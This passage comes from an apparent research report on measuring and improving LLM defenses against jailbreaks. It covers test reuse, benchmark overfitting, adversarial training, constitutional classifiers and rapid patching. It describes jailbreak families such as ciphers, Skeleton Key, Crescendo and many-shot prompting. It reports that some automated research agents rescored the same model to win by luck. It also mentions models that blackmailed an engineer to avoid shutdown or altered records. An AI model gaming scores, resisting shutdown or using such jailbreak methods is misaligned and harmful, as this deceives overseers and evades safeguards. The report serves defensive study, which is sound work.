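The developer would seem to have cut the attack success rate (ASR) by more than a third, even though all the defenses are equally good. On new prompts, the best-scoring defense's expected ASR is 20% again. With 150 candidates instead of 20, the best would score about 9.4%. With 20 candidates tested on 400 prompts each, the best would score about 16.3%.

The effect is smaller if all the candidates face the same 100 prompts, as they usually do. An unusually hard set of prompts then makes every candidate look worse, and only the errors they don't share can change the ranking.

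Real candidates also differ in quality, so selection tends to find a better one. Suppose their true ASRs have a standard deviation of 4 points around 20%, and sampling adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 4 points. The measured rates then have a standard deviation of about 5.7 points, and the best of 20 should score about 9.4%. On average, half of its apparent advantage is real, so its true ASR is about 14.7%. The developer was right to choose this candidate, but reporting 9.4% would make it look safer than it probably is. Testing it once on prompts not used in the selection gives an unbiased estimate.

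### What it costs to reuse a private test

Developers usually score a defense, change it based on the result and score it again, so each new version depends on the earlier scores. Statisticians call this adaptive data analysis. *Calibrating Noise to Variance in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Feldman and Steinke, 2017) summarizes how the error in the scores grows with the number of queries k (here, the versions scored) and shrinks with the number of test prompts n. The last column of the table shows how many times larger the test must be to keep the error the same when k rises from 100 to 10,000.

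| How the developer uses the test | Error grows in proportion to | Increase in prompts needed |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses every version in advance | √(log k / n) | 2 times |
| Adapts to exact scores | √(k / n) in bad cases | 100 times |
| Adapts to scores with added random noise | √(√(k log k) / n) at most | About 14 times |

Each exact score reveals a little about the particular prompts in the test. A developer who keeps every change that improves the score gradually fits the defense to those prompts, even without seeing them. Adding noise to the scores reduces how much they reveal.

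In bad cases, reusing a test k times and reporting exact scores is no better than splitting its prompts into k separate tests. Ordinary reuse may do much less damage, but overfitting does occur in practice. Kaggle, which runs data-analysis competitions, scores entries repeatedly on one hidden set and then once on another. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) reports that comparing the two scores frequently reveals significant overfitting to the reused set.

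*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) demonstrated the effect with random data. The experiment used 10,000 training examples and 10,000 test examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label. No classifier can be more than 50% accurate on such data. A simulated analyst kept attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, combined 500 of them into a classifier, and scored it on the same test set. The reported accuracy was over 63%.

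The proposed solution, Thresholdout, lets the analyst query the test set only through a program. If the training and test scores are close, the program reports only that they are close. If they differ by more than a slightly randomized threshold, it returns the test score with noise added. In the experiment, this prevented the overfitting, although the reported accuracy could be off by up to four points.

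Dwork and colleagues also give a simple rule for limited feedback. If earlier answers revealed b bits of information about the test set, the chance of a misleading result is at most 2^b times what it would be on new data. A safety tester could use this rule to estimate the cost of each answer. To measure one ASR to within 5 points with 95% confidence, a standard bound (Hoeffding's inequality) requires about 738 prompts. Each earlier bit adds about 139:

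n = (ln 40 + b × ln 2) / (2 × 0.05²).

Ten pass-or-fail answers followed by a final measurement would therefore need about 2,100 prompts, while eleven new tests would need about 8,100 in total. A score in whole percentage points has 101 possible values, or about 6.7 bits, so revealing one adds about 920 prompts to the size the test needs. Under this bound, writing a new test would take fewer prompts, about 740. These figures are worst-case guarantees and don't predict how much a typical developer would overfit.

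All these results assume that future cases come from the same distribution as the test set. They can keep a level 2 score reliable when developers reuse the test, but they don't apply to attack families that aren't in the test.

### Private, renewed and retired tests

| Remedy | What it helps prevent | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Private prompts | Training on the test | Outsiders can't check the prompts or labels |
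| Outside custodian | Developers choosing and grading their own test | Everyone has to trust the custodian |
| Limited submissions or coarse results | Selection by repeated scoring | Developers learn less about what to fix |
| Newly generated tests | Familiarity with old prompts | Scores are hard to compare across versions |
| Retirement of saturated tests | Claims based on a test that nearly every system passes | A long-running series of results ends |

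A custodian can also leak prompts accidentally. To test a commercial model through the developer's service, the custodian has to send the prompts to the developer, who may store them.

MLCommons, an industry and research consortium, combines several of these remedies in the general safety benchmark described in *AILuminate* (2025). The benchmark has 12,000 practice prompts for developers and another 12,000 for official tests. MLCommons has published only 10% of the practice set, although developers can request the rest. It also keeps reserve prompts that it can rotate into the official set to check for overfitting.

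Both sets are drawn at random from the same pool, so they should be about equally difficult. This avoids a problem with Young's comparison of guard models, in which the new prompts were harder by design. If a system gives unsafe answers to 10% of the prompts in each set, the difference between its two scores has a standard error of about 0.4 points. A gap of more than about 0.8 points would suggest the developer had fitted the system to the practice prompts. Finding no gap would show only that the system handles new prompts from the same pool.

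MLCommons keeps even more of its jailbreak test private. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that applies published attack techniques to 264 harmful requests. MLCommons doesn't disclose which attacks it uses, the finished prompts, or which models make up the judge, because developers could tune a system to the judge as well as to the prompts. Approved auditors can examine the evidence, and one member organization has reviewed the attack code. But because the techniques are public, developers may have trained against them even if they never saw these prompts.

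On average, the eight open-weight models gave unsafe answers to 11.1% of plain requests and 18.7% of disguised ones. However, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 gave fewer unsafe answers to disguised requests than to plain ones. Maple and colleagues suggest that models may have failed to understand some disguised requests, that the judge may have failed to decode the answers, or that models may have recognized the form of the jailbreak. Only the last would be a sign of patching, and the results don't show which explanation is correct.

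The judge's published error rates show what secrecy costs outsiders. In a set of responses labeled by people, it flagged 37.9% of the harmless ones and missed 16.4% of the harmful ones. If these rates applied to the whole benchmark, and p were the true share of harmful responses, the measured share would be

0.379 × (1 - p) + 0.836 × p.

This can't be lower than 37.9%, yet the measured averages are 11.1% and 18.7%. The labeled responses were probably much harder to judge than most in the benchmark, but outsiders can't confirm this without the data. Maple and colleagues warn against treating the absolute rates as precise.

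Renewing the test has made progress harder to measure. The average rise in unsafe answers under attack was 19.8 points in version 0.5 and 7.6 points in version 1.0. Maple and colleagues say the smaller rise isn't direct evidence that models became safer, because the models, requests, attacks and judge all changed. The three smaller models in the new test had an average rise of about 21 points, close to the old figure. MLCommons could make comparisons between versions more informative by running the same few models on both.

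Limiting how many times developers can run a test addresses selection, which keeping the test secret does not. In *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025) reviewed 26 benchmarks and listed unlimited runs by developers as one of 57 ways a benchmark can mislead its users. They estimate that restricting developers' ability to run evaluations on demand makes this failure 70% less likely. The estimate is expert judgment, not a measurement, and several of them also worked on MLCommons' jailbreak test. They add that a downloadable benchmark may advance the field faster than a private one, even if it becomes unreliable sooner for people choosing a product.

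### When a safety score tracks general ability

A safety benchmark can also mislead even if no one has overfitted to it. *Safetywashing* (2024), a meta-analysis covering dozens of models, found that scores on many safety benchmarks correlated strongly with both general abilities, such as knowledge and reasoning, and the computation used in training. The paper uses "safetywashing" to mean presenting an improvement in general ability as progress in safety.

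Overfitting raises a model's score on the test but not on similar new cases, so new prompts can expose it. In safetywashing, the score improves because the model is more capable rather than because its safety methods are better. That improvement may carry over fully to new cases, so new prompts can't expose it. To detect safetywashing, a tester has to check whether the model is safer than its general ability would predict. Jailbreaks complicate this check because some, such as the Base64 attack, work better on more capable models.

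### Automated researchers that optimize for benchmarks

AI agents that can test hundreds of training methods make these problems more pressing. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported assigning agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of unwanted behavior in small open-weight models. The behaviors included deception, susceptibility to prompt injection and compliance with jailbreaks.

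For each behavior, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, ran them and received scores on three to five named benchmarks or parts of benchmarks. They never saw the test examples, and a monitor rejected any method that trained on benchmark data. The agents optimized the geometric mean of the improvements, which falls to zero if the score on any one benchmark does not improve. A separate check rejected methods that clearly damaged general ability.

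For jailbreaks, the agents could optimize against suffixes, personas and rewritten requests. The held-out benchmark, StrongREJECT, used a different scoring method and an attack family absent from those tests, which makes it level 4 evidence. The held-out tests for power seeking and privacy came from other parts of a benchmark the agents had optimized for, so they are closer to level 2. For all ten behaviors, the top method beat the untrained model on the held-out test.

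Chen and colleagues then chose among the leading methods by their held-out scores, which made those scores part of the selection. They also tested the chosen methods with Petri, a tool in which one model invents new scenarios and tries to provoke the unwanted behavior over several turns. The chosen methods outperformed the untrained models in almost every comparison, and the gains carried over to larger models. But Petri didn't optimize its attacks against each finished method over many attempts, so this check falls short of a full level 5 test.

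The transfer depended on having several benchmarks to optimize for. When agents optimized for a single prompt-injection benchmark, the winning method closed 71% of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect one. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, it widened the gap by 12% and closed 2% of it, respectively. For jailbreaks, three teams each optimized for a different benchmark, and the median agent's best method closed 69%, 24% and 79% of the gap. On the tests each team hadn't optimized for, the winning methods made almost no difference on average. The agents hadn't seen any test examples in these experiments either, so scores alone were enough to guide them toward narrow fixes.

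Some of the highest scores on HarmBench came from models that refused too many harmless requests. Methods that failed an over-refusal check closed 80% of the gap, compared with 29% for methods that passed. Some of the methods that failed left a model answering only 6% of harmless requests. Without the check, a leaderboard would probably have favored the least useful models, an example of the extremal variant of Goodhart's law.

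Higher leaderboard scores also stopped bringing much further benefit in Petri, which scores models from 1 to 10, with lower scores being safer. For deception, the untrained model scored 7.5, a method from the middle of the leaderboard 5.4 and the winner 5.7. The difference between the two methods was well within the margin of error. For prompt injection, the scores were 8.7, 2.5 and 2.1, in the same order. Some methods may have ranked high by luck, which could explain the flattening, but Chen and colleagues tested only four methods for each of two behaviors and leave the cause open.

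According to Anthropic's summary of the study, the agents closed 85% of the deception gap, compared with 20% for human researchers. Those figures come from the benchmarks the agents had optimized for, and the human researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 scored methods, which Chen and colleagues acknowledge biases it upward. In Petri, the winning method lowered the score from 7.5 to 5.7, about 28% of the way to a perfect score of 1. The benchmark and Petri scales aren't equivalent, but the Petri result is a better guide to how the method works in new situations. For prompt injection, the same calculation gives 86%.

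A few agents discovered the selection effect on their own. The monitors flagged 39 of 1,601 methods as cheating, and in 26 of them an agent had scored the same model again, hoping for a better result. One agent called this "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". One lucky rerun reached the top three on its leaderboard, but Chen and colleagues didn't report it as a winning method.

The check on general ability was also coarse enough to miss a drop of up to about 11 to 13 points. Instruction-following scores fell with all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The safety gains weren't safetywashing in the usual sense, though, because the models didn't become broadly more capable.

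In a final experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 agents worked on an early version of Opus 4.8 and optimized for Petri, which had been the independent check in the main study. Their best result was 65%, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training. Because the agents optimized for Petri, the 65% can't show how well the training transfers to other tests.

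## Training defenses for attacks not yet published

A developer can try to defend against attacks that don't exist yet by generating new attacks during training, training on the techniques that known attacks share, teaching the model a policy and the reasons for it, or training on harmful content without any jailbreaks.

### Generating attacks during training

In adversarial training, the developer attacks the model repeatedly while training it:

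1. Run an attack search against the current version of the model.
2. Keep the prompts that get harmful answers.
3. Train the model to refuse them, mixing in harmless requests with helpful answers.
4. Attack the updated model and repeat.

If θ stands for the model's parameters and A for the attacks the search can produce, training looks for the θ that minimizes

the average over harmful requests x of [ the largest L(θ, a(x)) among attacks a in A ],

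where L is high when the model answers harmfully. A fixed attack set replaces A with a list written in advance. Once the model refuses everything on the list, L is close to zero and further training on it teaches very little. A search inside the loop keeps finding the weaknesses that remain, including any that the last update created.

Search quality matters because there are so many possible attacks. Help Net Security's *Automated LLM red teaming gets a learning layer* describes a public dataset with about 50,500 harmful requests and 13,311 jailbreak tactics. Combining one request with two tactics gives about 4.5 trillion possible attacks, or more than 8 trillion if the order of the tactics counts. Suppose one random combination in 100 works at first. A batch of 10,000 then yields 100 useful training examples. If training lowers the rate to one in 10,000, the same batch yields one. The article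 covers Adaptive Instruction Composition, a method that learns from its successes which combinations to try next, so it wastes fewer attempts.

But the formula doesn't guarantee protection against attacks outside A. R2D2, for example, was trained against optimized suffixes but was still vulnerable to requests phrased in the past tense. Protection can be incomplete even against attacks in A, because a search rarely finds the strongest one. Gemini 2.5 remained vulnerable to new attacks generated by the same methods that had supplied its training data. *Adversarial Déjà Vu* (Dabas, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) says adversarial training often fails against new jailbreaks both because the optimization is hard and because it is hard to decide in advance what attackers might do.

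### Training on the skills that attacks share

Dabas and colleagues propose that new jailbreaks mostly recombine techniques from older ones. They used an automated pipeline to extract these techniques, which they call adversarial skills, from 32 attack papers published over two years. They then compressed the skills into a smaller dictionary and used language models to write a readable description of each entry.

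In its standard form, dictionary learning represents an example x as a weighted sum of entries d₁ to dₘ,

x ≈ w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₘdₘ,

with most of the weights equal to zero. If an attack combines a persona with a cipher, two entries should account for most of it. Whatever the sum fails to reproduce is the residual.

Dabas and colleagues report that a few earlier skills explain unseen attacks well, and that the explanations improve steadily as the dictionary covers more skills. They then trained models on varied combinations of skills instead of individual attacks. According to their abstract, this substantially improved robustness to unseen attacks, including multi-turn attacks, and kept over-refusal low.

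They also conclude that covering more skills matters, not just adding more data. This may be because new skills allow many more combinations. Thirty skills can form 4,060 different sets of three, and sixty can form 34,220. Writing more examples with the same thirty skills adds no new sets. But a combination can still contain a skill that training never covered. If the dictionary has 90% of the skills attackers use, and each attack draws three independently, the dictionary contains all three skills for only 73% of attacks. At 80% coverage, the figure is 51%.

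The steady improvement is weaker evidence for the hypothesis than it sounds. Adding an entry to a dictionary can't make the best possible explanation worse, because the new entry can always have a weight of zero. Broad descriptions also fit almost anything. If one skill is "misdirection", most future jailbreaks will seem to use it, whether or not the trained model resists them.

A truly new skill would leave a large residual that no combination of existing dictionary entries could remove. Optimized suffixes would probably have left one when they first appeared, since a dictionary built from personas and invented scenarios contains nothing like a string of meaningless tokens. New skills can also become possible when models gain new abilities, as cipher attacks did once models could read ciphers.

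One could test the hypothesis by freezing the dictionary and the trained model on a chosen date, then recording the residual and success rate of every attack published later. Many large residuals would count against the idea that new attacks are recombinations. If attacks with small residuals often succeeded, the dictionary would be adequate but the training would not.

Pu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested a similar idea in *Beyond Surface-Level Detection*. They broke 13 jailbreak techniques down into 21 basic manipulations, such as replacing words or translating them, and trained models to look for these step by step before answering. A second round of training rewarded the models for proposing manipulations that weren't on the list. The table averages their attack success rates for Qwen2.5-7B on JailbreakBench.

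| Defense | Three "seen" attacks | Four "unseen" attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 92% |
| STAIR | 36% | 48% |
| R2D | 7% | 29% |
| SafeDecoding | 4% | 10% |
| Their method | 1% | 4% |

A fall from 92% to 4% is large, but Pu and colleagues distinguish seen from unseen attacks loosely. They call an attack seen if the listed manipulations largely cover it. Flip, which they call unseen, reverses text, and their list includes syntactic inversion, so Flip may be closer to a new variant (level 3) than to a held-out family. All four are existing attacks that nobody designed against this defense.

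### Reasoning over a written policy

Guan and colleagues at OpenAI introduced deliberative alignment in 2024. They gave a model a safety policy along with each request and had it write out how the policy applied. They then removed the policy from the prompt and fine-tuned the model on the reasoning and the answer, so that it learned to recall the policy. In a second stage, a grader with access to the policy rewarded good answers. They reported better resistance to jailbreaks, fewer refusals of harmless requests and better generalization beyond the training data.

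In principle, this should carry over to encodings and languages, because a policy describes harm regardless of format. Once the model restates an encoded request in plain words in its reasoning, it can apply the policy as usual. The remaining risk is that the model misjudges a request it understands, as o1-preview often did with past-tense requests.

Recent results on encodings are mixed. Two of the defenses in the table, R2D and STAIR, also train a model to reason about safety before it answers, although not over OpenAI's policy. In Pu and colleagues' tests, Flip still succeeded 32% of the time against R2D and 53% against STAIR, compared with 94% with no defense. So reasoning helped, but far from reliably. (Researchers who compare their own method with others have less reason to tune the others well.)

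For languages, the clearest figures come from ordinary safety fine-tuning, without any reasoning. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that this training lowered the average attack success rate on Qwen3-8B from 21.7% to 17.1%. The rate fell from 13.3% to 5.7% in Korean and from 9.5% to 2.5% in Thai, but rose from 19.7% to 35.9% in Javanese and stayed at about 95% in Swahili. The judge may be partly responsible for the Swahili figure, which is far higher than the others, because a judge can mistake a confused answer in a language the model handles poorly for a harmful one.

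*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) offers a possible explanation for poor transfer. In the models it studied, harmful prompts in low-resource languages were only weakly connected to the internal patterns associated with safety in English. This evidence is correlational. A model that translated the request in its reasoning might avoid the problem, but neither study tested that.

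*Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) trains the reasoning process to generalize. It pairs each training prompt with a randomly chosen set of principles, and the model learns to draft an answer, criticize it against those principles and revise it. The tests use new principles and new subject areas, which brings them closer to held-out testing of a policy than most work. However, they measure how well answers follow the principles and don't include jailbreaks.

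### Reasons against near-test examples

The obvious way to fix a model that fails a test is to train it on scenarios that resemble the test. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compares this with training on reasons. It studies agentic misalignment, in which a model acting on its own does something like blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. This isn't a jailbreak, but it raises the same question of whether training transfers to new situations. The table gives the average rate of misaligned actions by Claude Sonnet 4 in three test scenarios.

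| Added training data | Tokens | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Near-test scenarios in which the model behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Near-test scenarios in which it also explains its values | About 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

In the last row's training data, the user has the dilemma and the model only gives advice, which is quite unlike the test. This training still matched the best near-test training with about 1/28 of the data, and it gave the best overall result on a separate automated audit. Near-test training lowered the score on the test it resembled but didn't reduce misalignment on held-out audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on near-test scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than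 Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training.

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons matter more than the actions. Their experiments support this but don't isolate the effect of the reasons. The most important step in making the advice data was having Claude rewrite each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave. Without this step, the rate was 19%. But rewriting may improve answers in several ways besides adding reasons. The researchers also tried many datasets against the same three scenarios, so some of the best dataset's advantage there may be luck, and the separate audit is better evidence.

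They still consider direct training sensible for a narrow problem, such as one specific jailbreak. They object to it when the test is a proxy for a wider failure, because the score improves and the developer loses a way to detect the rest of that failure.

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) show in *Model Spec Midtraining* that explanations can change what a model learns from the same examples. They first trained one copy of Llama 3.1-8B on documents that explained a set of cheese preferences by affordability, and another on documents that explained them by American values. They then trained both copies on identical conversations expressing those preferences. The first copy came to prefer cheaper art and transport, while the second took more pro-American political positions. The conversations fitted both explanations, just as examples of refusing harmful past-tense requests fit both "refuse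 harm" and "refuse the past tense".

In a more realistic test, they trained models on documents explaining a policy and then on ordinary conversations that followed it. Misaligned actions by AI agents fell from 68% to 5% on Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% on Qwen3-32B. A baseline built on the first stage of deliberative alignment lowered the rates only to 48% and 14%. With much more training data, the baseline also brought the rate close to zero on Qwen3-32B, so its disadvantage came partly from having too few examples.

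Li and colleagues also compared kinds of policy. Given only a list of rules, Qwen2.5-32B reinterpreted its safety policy to justify a harmful action in 20% of cases. Adding detailed subrules lowered this to 12%, and explaining the purpose of each rule lowered it to 2%. A developer who relies on a model's reasoning over a policy therefore has to check how the model applies the policy as well as whether it recalls it.

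OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* compares a model similar to o4-mini trained on 230,000 documents about AI systems that behave well with another trained on documents about systems that behave badly. The two differed on questions close to the documents. After further training in reasoning, they scored about the same on most realistic conversations, and on agent tasks neither differed much from a model not trained on such documents.

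The two findings are compatible. OpenAI left out safety training after the documents to isolate the documents' effect, and Li and colleagues found that neither documents nor demonstrations alone came close to the result of combining them. The documents also differed, since OpenAI's were stories about particular choices and Li and colleagues' were explanations of a policy. The negative result still rules out the idea that reading about good behavior is enough.

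Good results on one misalignment test also don't rule out other failures. After reporting progress on blackmail, Anthropic explored other simulated workplaces and described four more failures in frontier models: altering records, hiding a code change, mislabeling a transcript and coaching a human go-between.

### Classifiers built from a written constitution

A written policy can also guide the training of a separate classifier. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic wrote a constitution listing kinds of permitted and forbidden content, had a language model generate requests and answers of each kind, and rewrote these in other languages and in the style of known jailbreaks. They then trained one classifier to check the user's input and another to check the answer as the model produces it.

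The constitution covers a broad range of harmful topics, but coverage of attack forms still depends on the rewriting. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists the method among those that need jailbreak data. The output classifier has an advantage over refusal training because a useful answer has to contain the harmful information, however the attacker phrases the request. The classifier can look for that information unless the answer is itself disguised.

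Sharma and colleagues had people attack a prototype for more than 3,000 hours. No one found a universal jailbreak, a single method that drew detailed answers to most of the forbidden questions. This is level 5 evidence, but the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical. A later version raised refusals of ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points and needed 23.7% more computation. The researchers tested that version mainly with automated attacks on held-out topics. When Anthropic opened a demonstration to the public in February 2025, four people got through all its levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

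So the strongest human test and the lowest over-refusal figure come from different versions. Complex ciphers remain a weakness, as Zhu and colleagues found when they tested Anthropic's current classifier.

### Training without jailbreak examples

The simplest way to get broad robustness is to train on plain harmful requests and hope the model learns to recognize harm in any form. In *AttentionSwitch*, Obidov, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested how much jailbreak examples add. Their defense leaves the model's parameters unchanged and scales the outputs of 20% of its attention heads, multiplying each by a positive number that depends on the prompt. This strengthens some heads and weakens others. Training chooses the heads and the multipliers together, using only 15 harmful and 15 harmless prompts.

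One version of the defense was trained on plain harmful requests, and another on a mix of plain requests, hand-written jailbreaks and GCG suffixes. Both were tested on five models, with 2,115 harmful prompts per model covering nine types of attack. The first version rejected 96.44% of the prompts and the second rejected 96.58%.

A difference this small, about 15 of 10,575 prompts, shows little about whether jailbreak examples are necessary. When Obidov and colleagues repeated the mixed training with three random seeds, the average was 96.74%, so rerunning the same method changed the result about as much as removing the jailbreaks did. Their judge also disagreed with human raters on 2.8% of answers.

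The near tie also comes partly from larger differences on individual models that cancel out. On Gemma 3, the version trained on plain requests let through 40 of the 2,115 prompts and the mixed version let through 3. On DeepSeek 7B, the plain-request version let through 138 and the mixed version 167. With only five training examples of each kind, some of these differences are probably due to chance. Although the mixed version was trained on hand-written jailbreaks, on DeepSeek it rejected 73% of them, compared with 93% for the version trained only on plain requests.

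The tests leave little room for a difference to appear. Without any defense, the five models already rejected 71% of the prompts. One of the nine attack types is the plain harmful request itself, and six are strings that an algorithm optimized in much the same way as GCG, so the tests cover only about three jailbreak families. Still, the version trained on plain requests has good level 4 results. It rejected 94% of hand-written jailbreaks, up from 57%, and 94% of prompts from PAIR, up from 49%. Over-refusal rose only slightly, from 8.6% to 10.3%. Models given ordinary fine-tuning on the mixed set of 30 examples also rejected 96% of attacks, but they answered only 25% of harmless requests.

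Obidov and colleagues then ran GCG and PAIR directly against the version trained on plain requests. The undefended models scored the same in both tests, which suggests that the static prompts came from attacks on those models. The table shows the share of PAIR prompts that each model didn't reject.

| Model | No defense | Defended, static prompts | Defended, adaptive prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.5% | 1.7% | 21.7% |
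| DeepSeek 7B | 62.1% | 15.3% | 27.7% |
| OpenChat 3.5 7B | 69.8% | 10.6% | 24.7% |
| Vicuna 13B | 52.8% | 0.9% | 7.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 42.1% | 2.6% | 10.6% |

On Llama, the static test makes the defense look nearly perfect. Under adaptive attack, its 6.8-point improvement over no defense is within the margin of error for 235 prompts, if the two samples are treated as independent. On the other four models, the defense still stopped more than half of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. On average, GCG attacks succeeded 30% of the time without the defense, 4% in the static test and 11% in the adaptive test.

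The researchers don't report an adaptive test of the mixed version. Such a test would have been more informative than the static comparison, because the two versions might differ a good deal once attackers adjust to them. If they turned out equally vulnerable, that would be better evidence that the jailbreak examples added nothing.

Zhang and colleagues' detector, MTK, also needs no jailbreak examples. At each layer of a model, it measures how close a prompt's activations are to those of known harmless prompts, and it flags prompts whose path through the layers is unusual. On Llama 2 7B, it caught 95% of jailbreaks. It wrongly flagged 5% of ordinary prompts and 2% of harmless prompts that contained alarming words.

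An attacker with full knowledge of the detector lowered its detection rate to 85% in a test on Vicuna 7B. The 95% comes from a different model, so the ten-point gap doesn't measure the effect of the adaptive attack. HiddenDetect, an older detector, is a more useful comparison. When Zhang and colleagues attacked it in a similar way, its detection rate fell almost to zero.

MTK's false alarms would be a serious problem in a chatbot. If one prompt in 1,000 is a jailbreak, the detector would catch 950 of the 1,000 jailbreaks in a million prompts, but it would also flag about 50,000 harmless prompts. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more attacks.

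### Which methods have level 4 and level 5 evidence

The table puts the main results side by side. A dash means that there is no adaptive result to compare.

| Method | Level 4, held-out attacks | Level 5, adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Training on generated attacks | R2D2 answered 98% of past-tense requests | The best new attack on Gemini 2.5 succeeded 94.6% of the time in the calendar scenario |
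| Skill combinations (Dabas and colleagues) | Substantial improvement reported | – |
| Reasoning about listed manipulations (Pu and colleagues) | Success fell from 92% to 4% | – |
| Reasoning over a policy | o1-preview answered 78% of past-tense requests | – |
| Constitution-based classifiers | Most of 28 jailbreaks almost never worked, but some ciphers did | No universal jailbreak against the prototype, one against a public demonstration |
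| AttentionSwitch, trained on plain requests | PAIR fell from 51% to 6% | PAIR fell from 51% to 18% |
| MTK | Caught 95% of jailbreaks on Llama 2 | Caught 85% on Vicuna |

Training on reasons isn't in the table because the studies measured misaligned actions instead of resistance to attackers. Its result on held-out audits corresponds roughly to level 4.

The entries with a dash may hold up well, but a good level 4 result doesn't predict that they will. Circuit Breakers, which its developers also presented as general protection, failed every time against an attack trained to beat it.

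The level 5 entries were tested with very different amounts of effort. People who were free to try anything spent thousands of hours attacking the constitution-based classifiers. AttentionSwitch was tested against two automated attacks, and MTK against a modified version of one of them, in each case by the team that built the defense. Both attacks date from 2023, and neither study tried a newer one, such as the reinforcement-learning search that broke Circuit Breakers.

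## Patching as a continuing process

If attackers eventually get past every fixed defense, a developer can still limit the damage by finding and blocking each new attack quickly. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, propose this as an alternative to building one system that resists everything. They point out that people publicly broke even strong defenses, such as Circuit Breakers, within hours of release. On this view, a narrow patch is no failure, and the thing to evaluate is the process that produces patches. If people use an attack at a steady rate until a patch stops it completely, then

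harm from the attack = harm per day × (days until the developer notices + days until the patch is out).

Faster patching therefore helps much more when detection is also fast. Suppose a developer cuts the time from noticing an attack to releasing a patch from 65 hours to 20. This reduces the total harm by only about 6% if the attack went unnoticed for 30 days, but by half if the developer noticed it within a day.

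### Learning from one example of each attack

Peng and colleagues built RapidResponseBench to measure how well a defense adapts after seeing a few successful attacks. The benchmark uses six jailbreak strategies, each with an altered version that the defense doesn't see in advance.

| Strategy | How it works | What changes in the unseen variant |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | An attacking model refines a prompt until it works | Adds translation, random characters and misspellings |
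| ReNeLLM | Hides the request in a table or a piece of code to complete | Uses a paragraph to complete instead |
| Skeleton Key | Asks the model to attach a warning instead of refusing | Also asks for an agreeable opening |
| Many-shot | Fills the prompt with examples of harmful answers | Uses more examples |
| Crescendo | Leads up to the request over several turns | Encodes the messages |
| Cipher | Writes the request in a Caesar cipher or ASCII codes | Uses Morse code |

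Starting from one observed example, a language model writes up to 1,000 similar prompts about other harmful topics for each strategy. Peng and colleagues call this jailbreak proliferation. They then tried five ways of using the examples:

- Regex has a model write text-matching rules that block similar prompts.
- Guard fine-tuning trains the input classifier, Llama Guard 2, on the examples and on harmless prompts.
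- Embedding trains a simpler classifier on numerical representations of the prompts.
- Guard few-shot shows the input classifier the five most similar known attacks each time it judges a prompt.
- Defense prompt adds a passage to the user's message that reminds the model to consider whether the request is ethical.

Guard fine-tuning worked best. With one example per strategy, it cut the attack success rate by 99.6% on new requests using the same strategies and by 93.6% on the unseen variants, averaged over GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. Regex also cut the rate by a factor of more than 15 on the same strategies, but its advantage shrank much more on the variants, as expected of rules that match particular wording.

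After guard fine-tuning, the average attack success rate across both kinds of test was 12% with no generated examples and about 1.3% with 1,000 per strategy. Using the strongest model to generate the examples instead of the weakest lowered the rate by about 40%, though the rate didn't fall steadily across the models in between.

Many of the generated examples were poor imitations. One encoded prompt, which was supposed to be a request for help hacking into a network, decodes to a muddled question about keeping network access secure. Training on such examples could still teach the classifier to block encoded text regardless of its content. The harmless training prompts wouldn't correct this, because they came from WildChat, a collection of ordinary ChatGPT conversations that probably contains few ciphers.

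The over-refusal test wouldn't reveal the problem either, because it also used WildChat. Refusals of those prompts barely rose, but Peng and colleagues acknowledge that this is partly because the fine-tuning fitted the classifier to WildChat.

### What "out-of-distribution" means here

Peng and colleagues call the altered attacks out-of-distribution, but they are new variants of known attacks, such as Morse code after a Caesar cipher. The 93.6% result is therefore level 3 evidence. The benchmark has no held-out attack family, since the defense sees an example of every strategy it will face.

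Some of the variants are also less new than they look. The PAIR variant adds translation, random characters and misspellings, but ReNeLLM already uses all three, and the classifier trained on both strategies at once.

The percentages are also relative reductions. If a variant worked on half of all requests before the patch, a 93.6% reduction would leave it working on 3.2%. An attacker who made 20 independent attempts at that rate would still have about a 48% chance of succeeding at least once.

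Peng and colleagues didn't test the method against attackers who know how it works, and they say such attackers might design attacks to evade it. An obvious choice would be an attack that the generating model can't imitate well.

### From detection to release at one company

Since April 2026, the security company Sangfor has used a largely automated patching process for the guard model it sells to businesses. In *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe the process and report results from its first months. Several of them work at Sangfor, so these are the developer's own figures.

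The process starts with detection. Sangfor's security team collects attacks from customers, internal tests, new papers and online forums. A program also searches live traffic for conversations that differ in meaning from the training data, and alerts the team once it finds at least 30 similar ones. Someone who uses a new attack only a few times will probably not trigger an alert. A person confirms every case before training begins, partly to stop outsiders from poisoning the training data.

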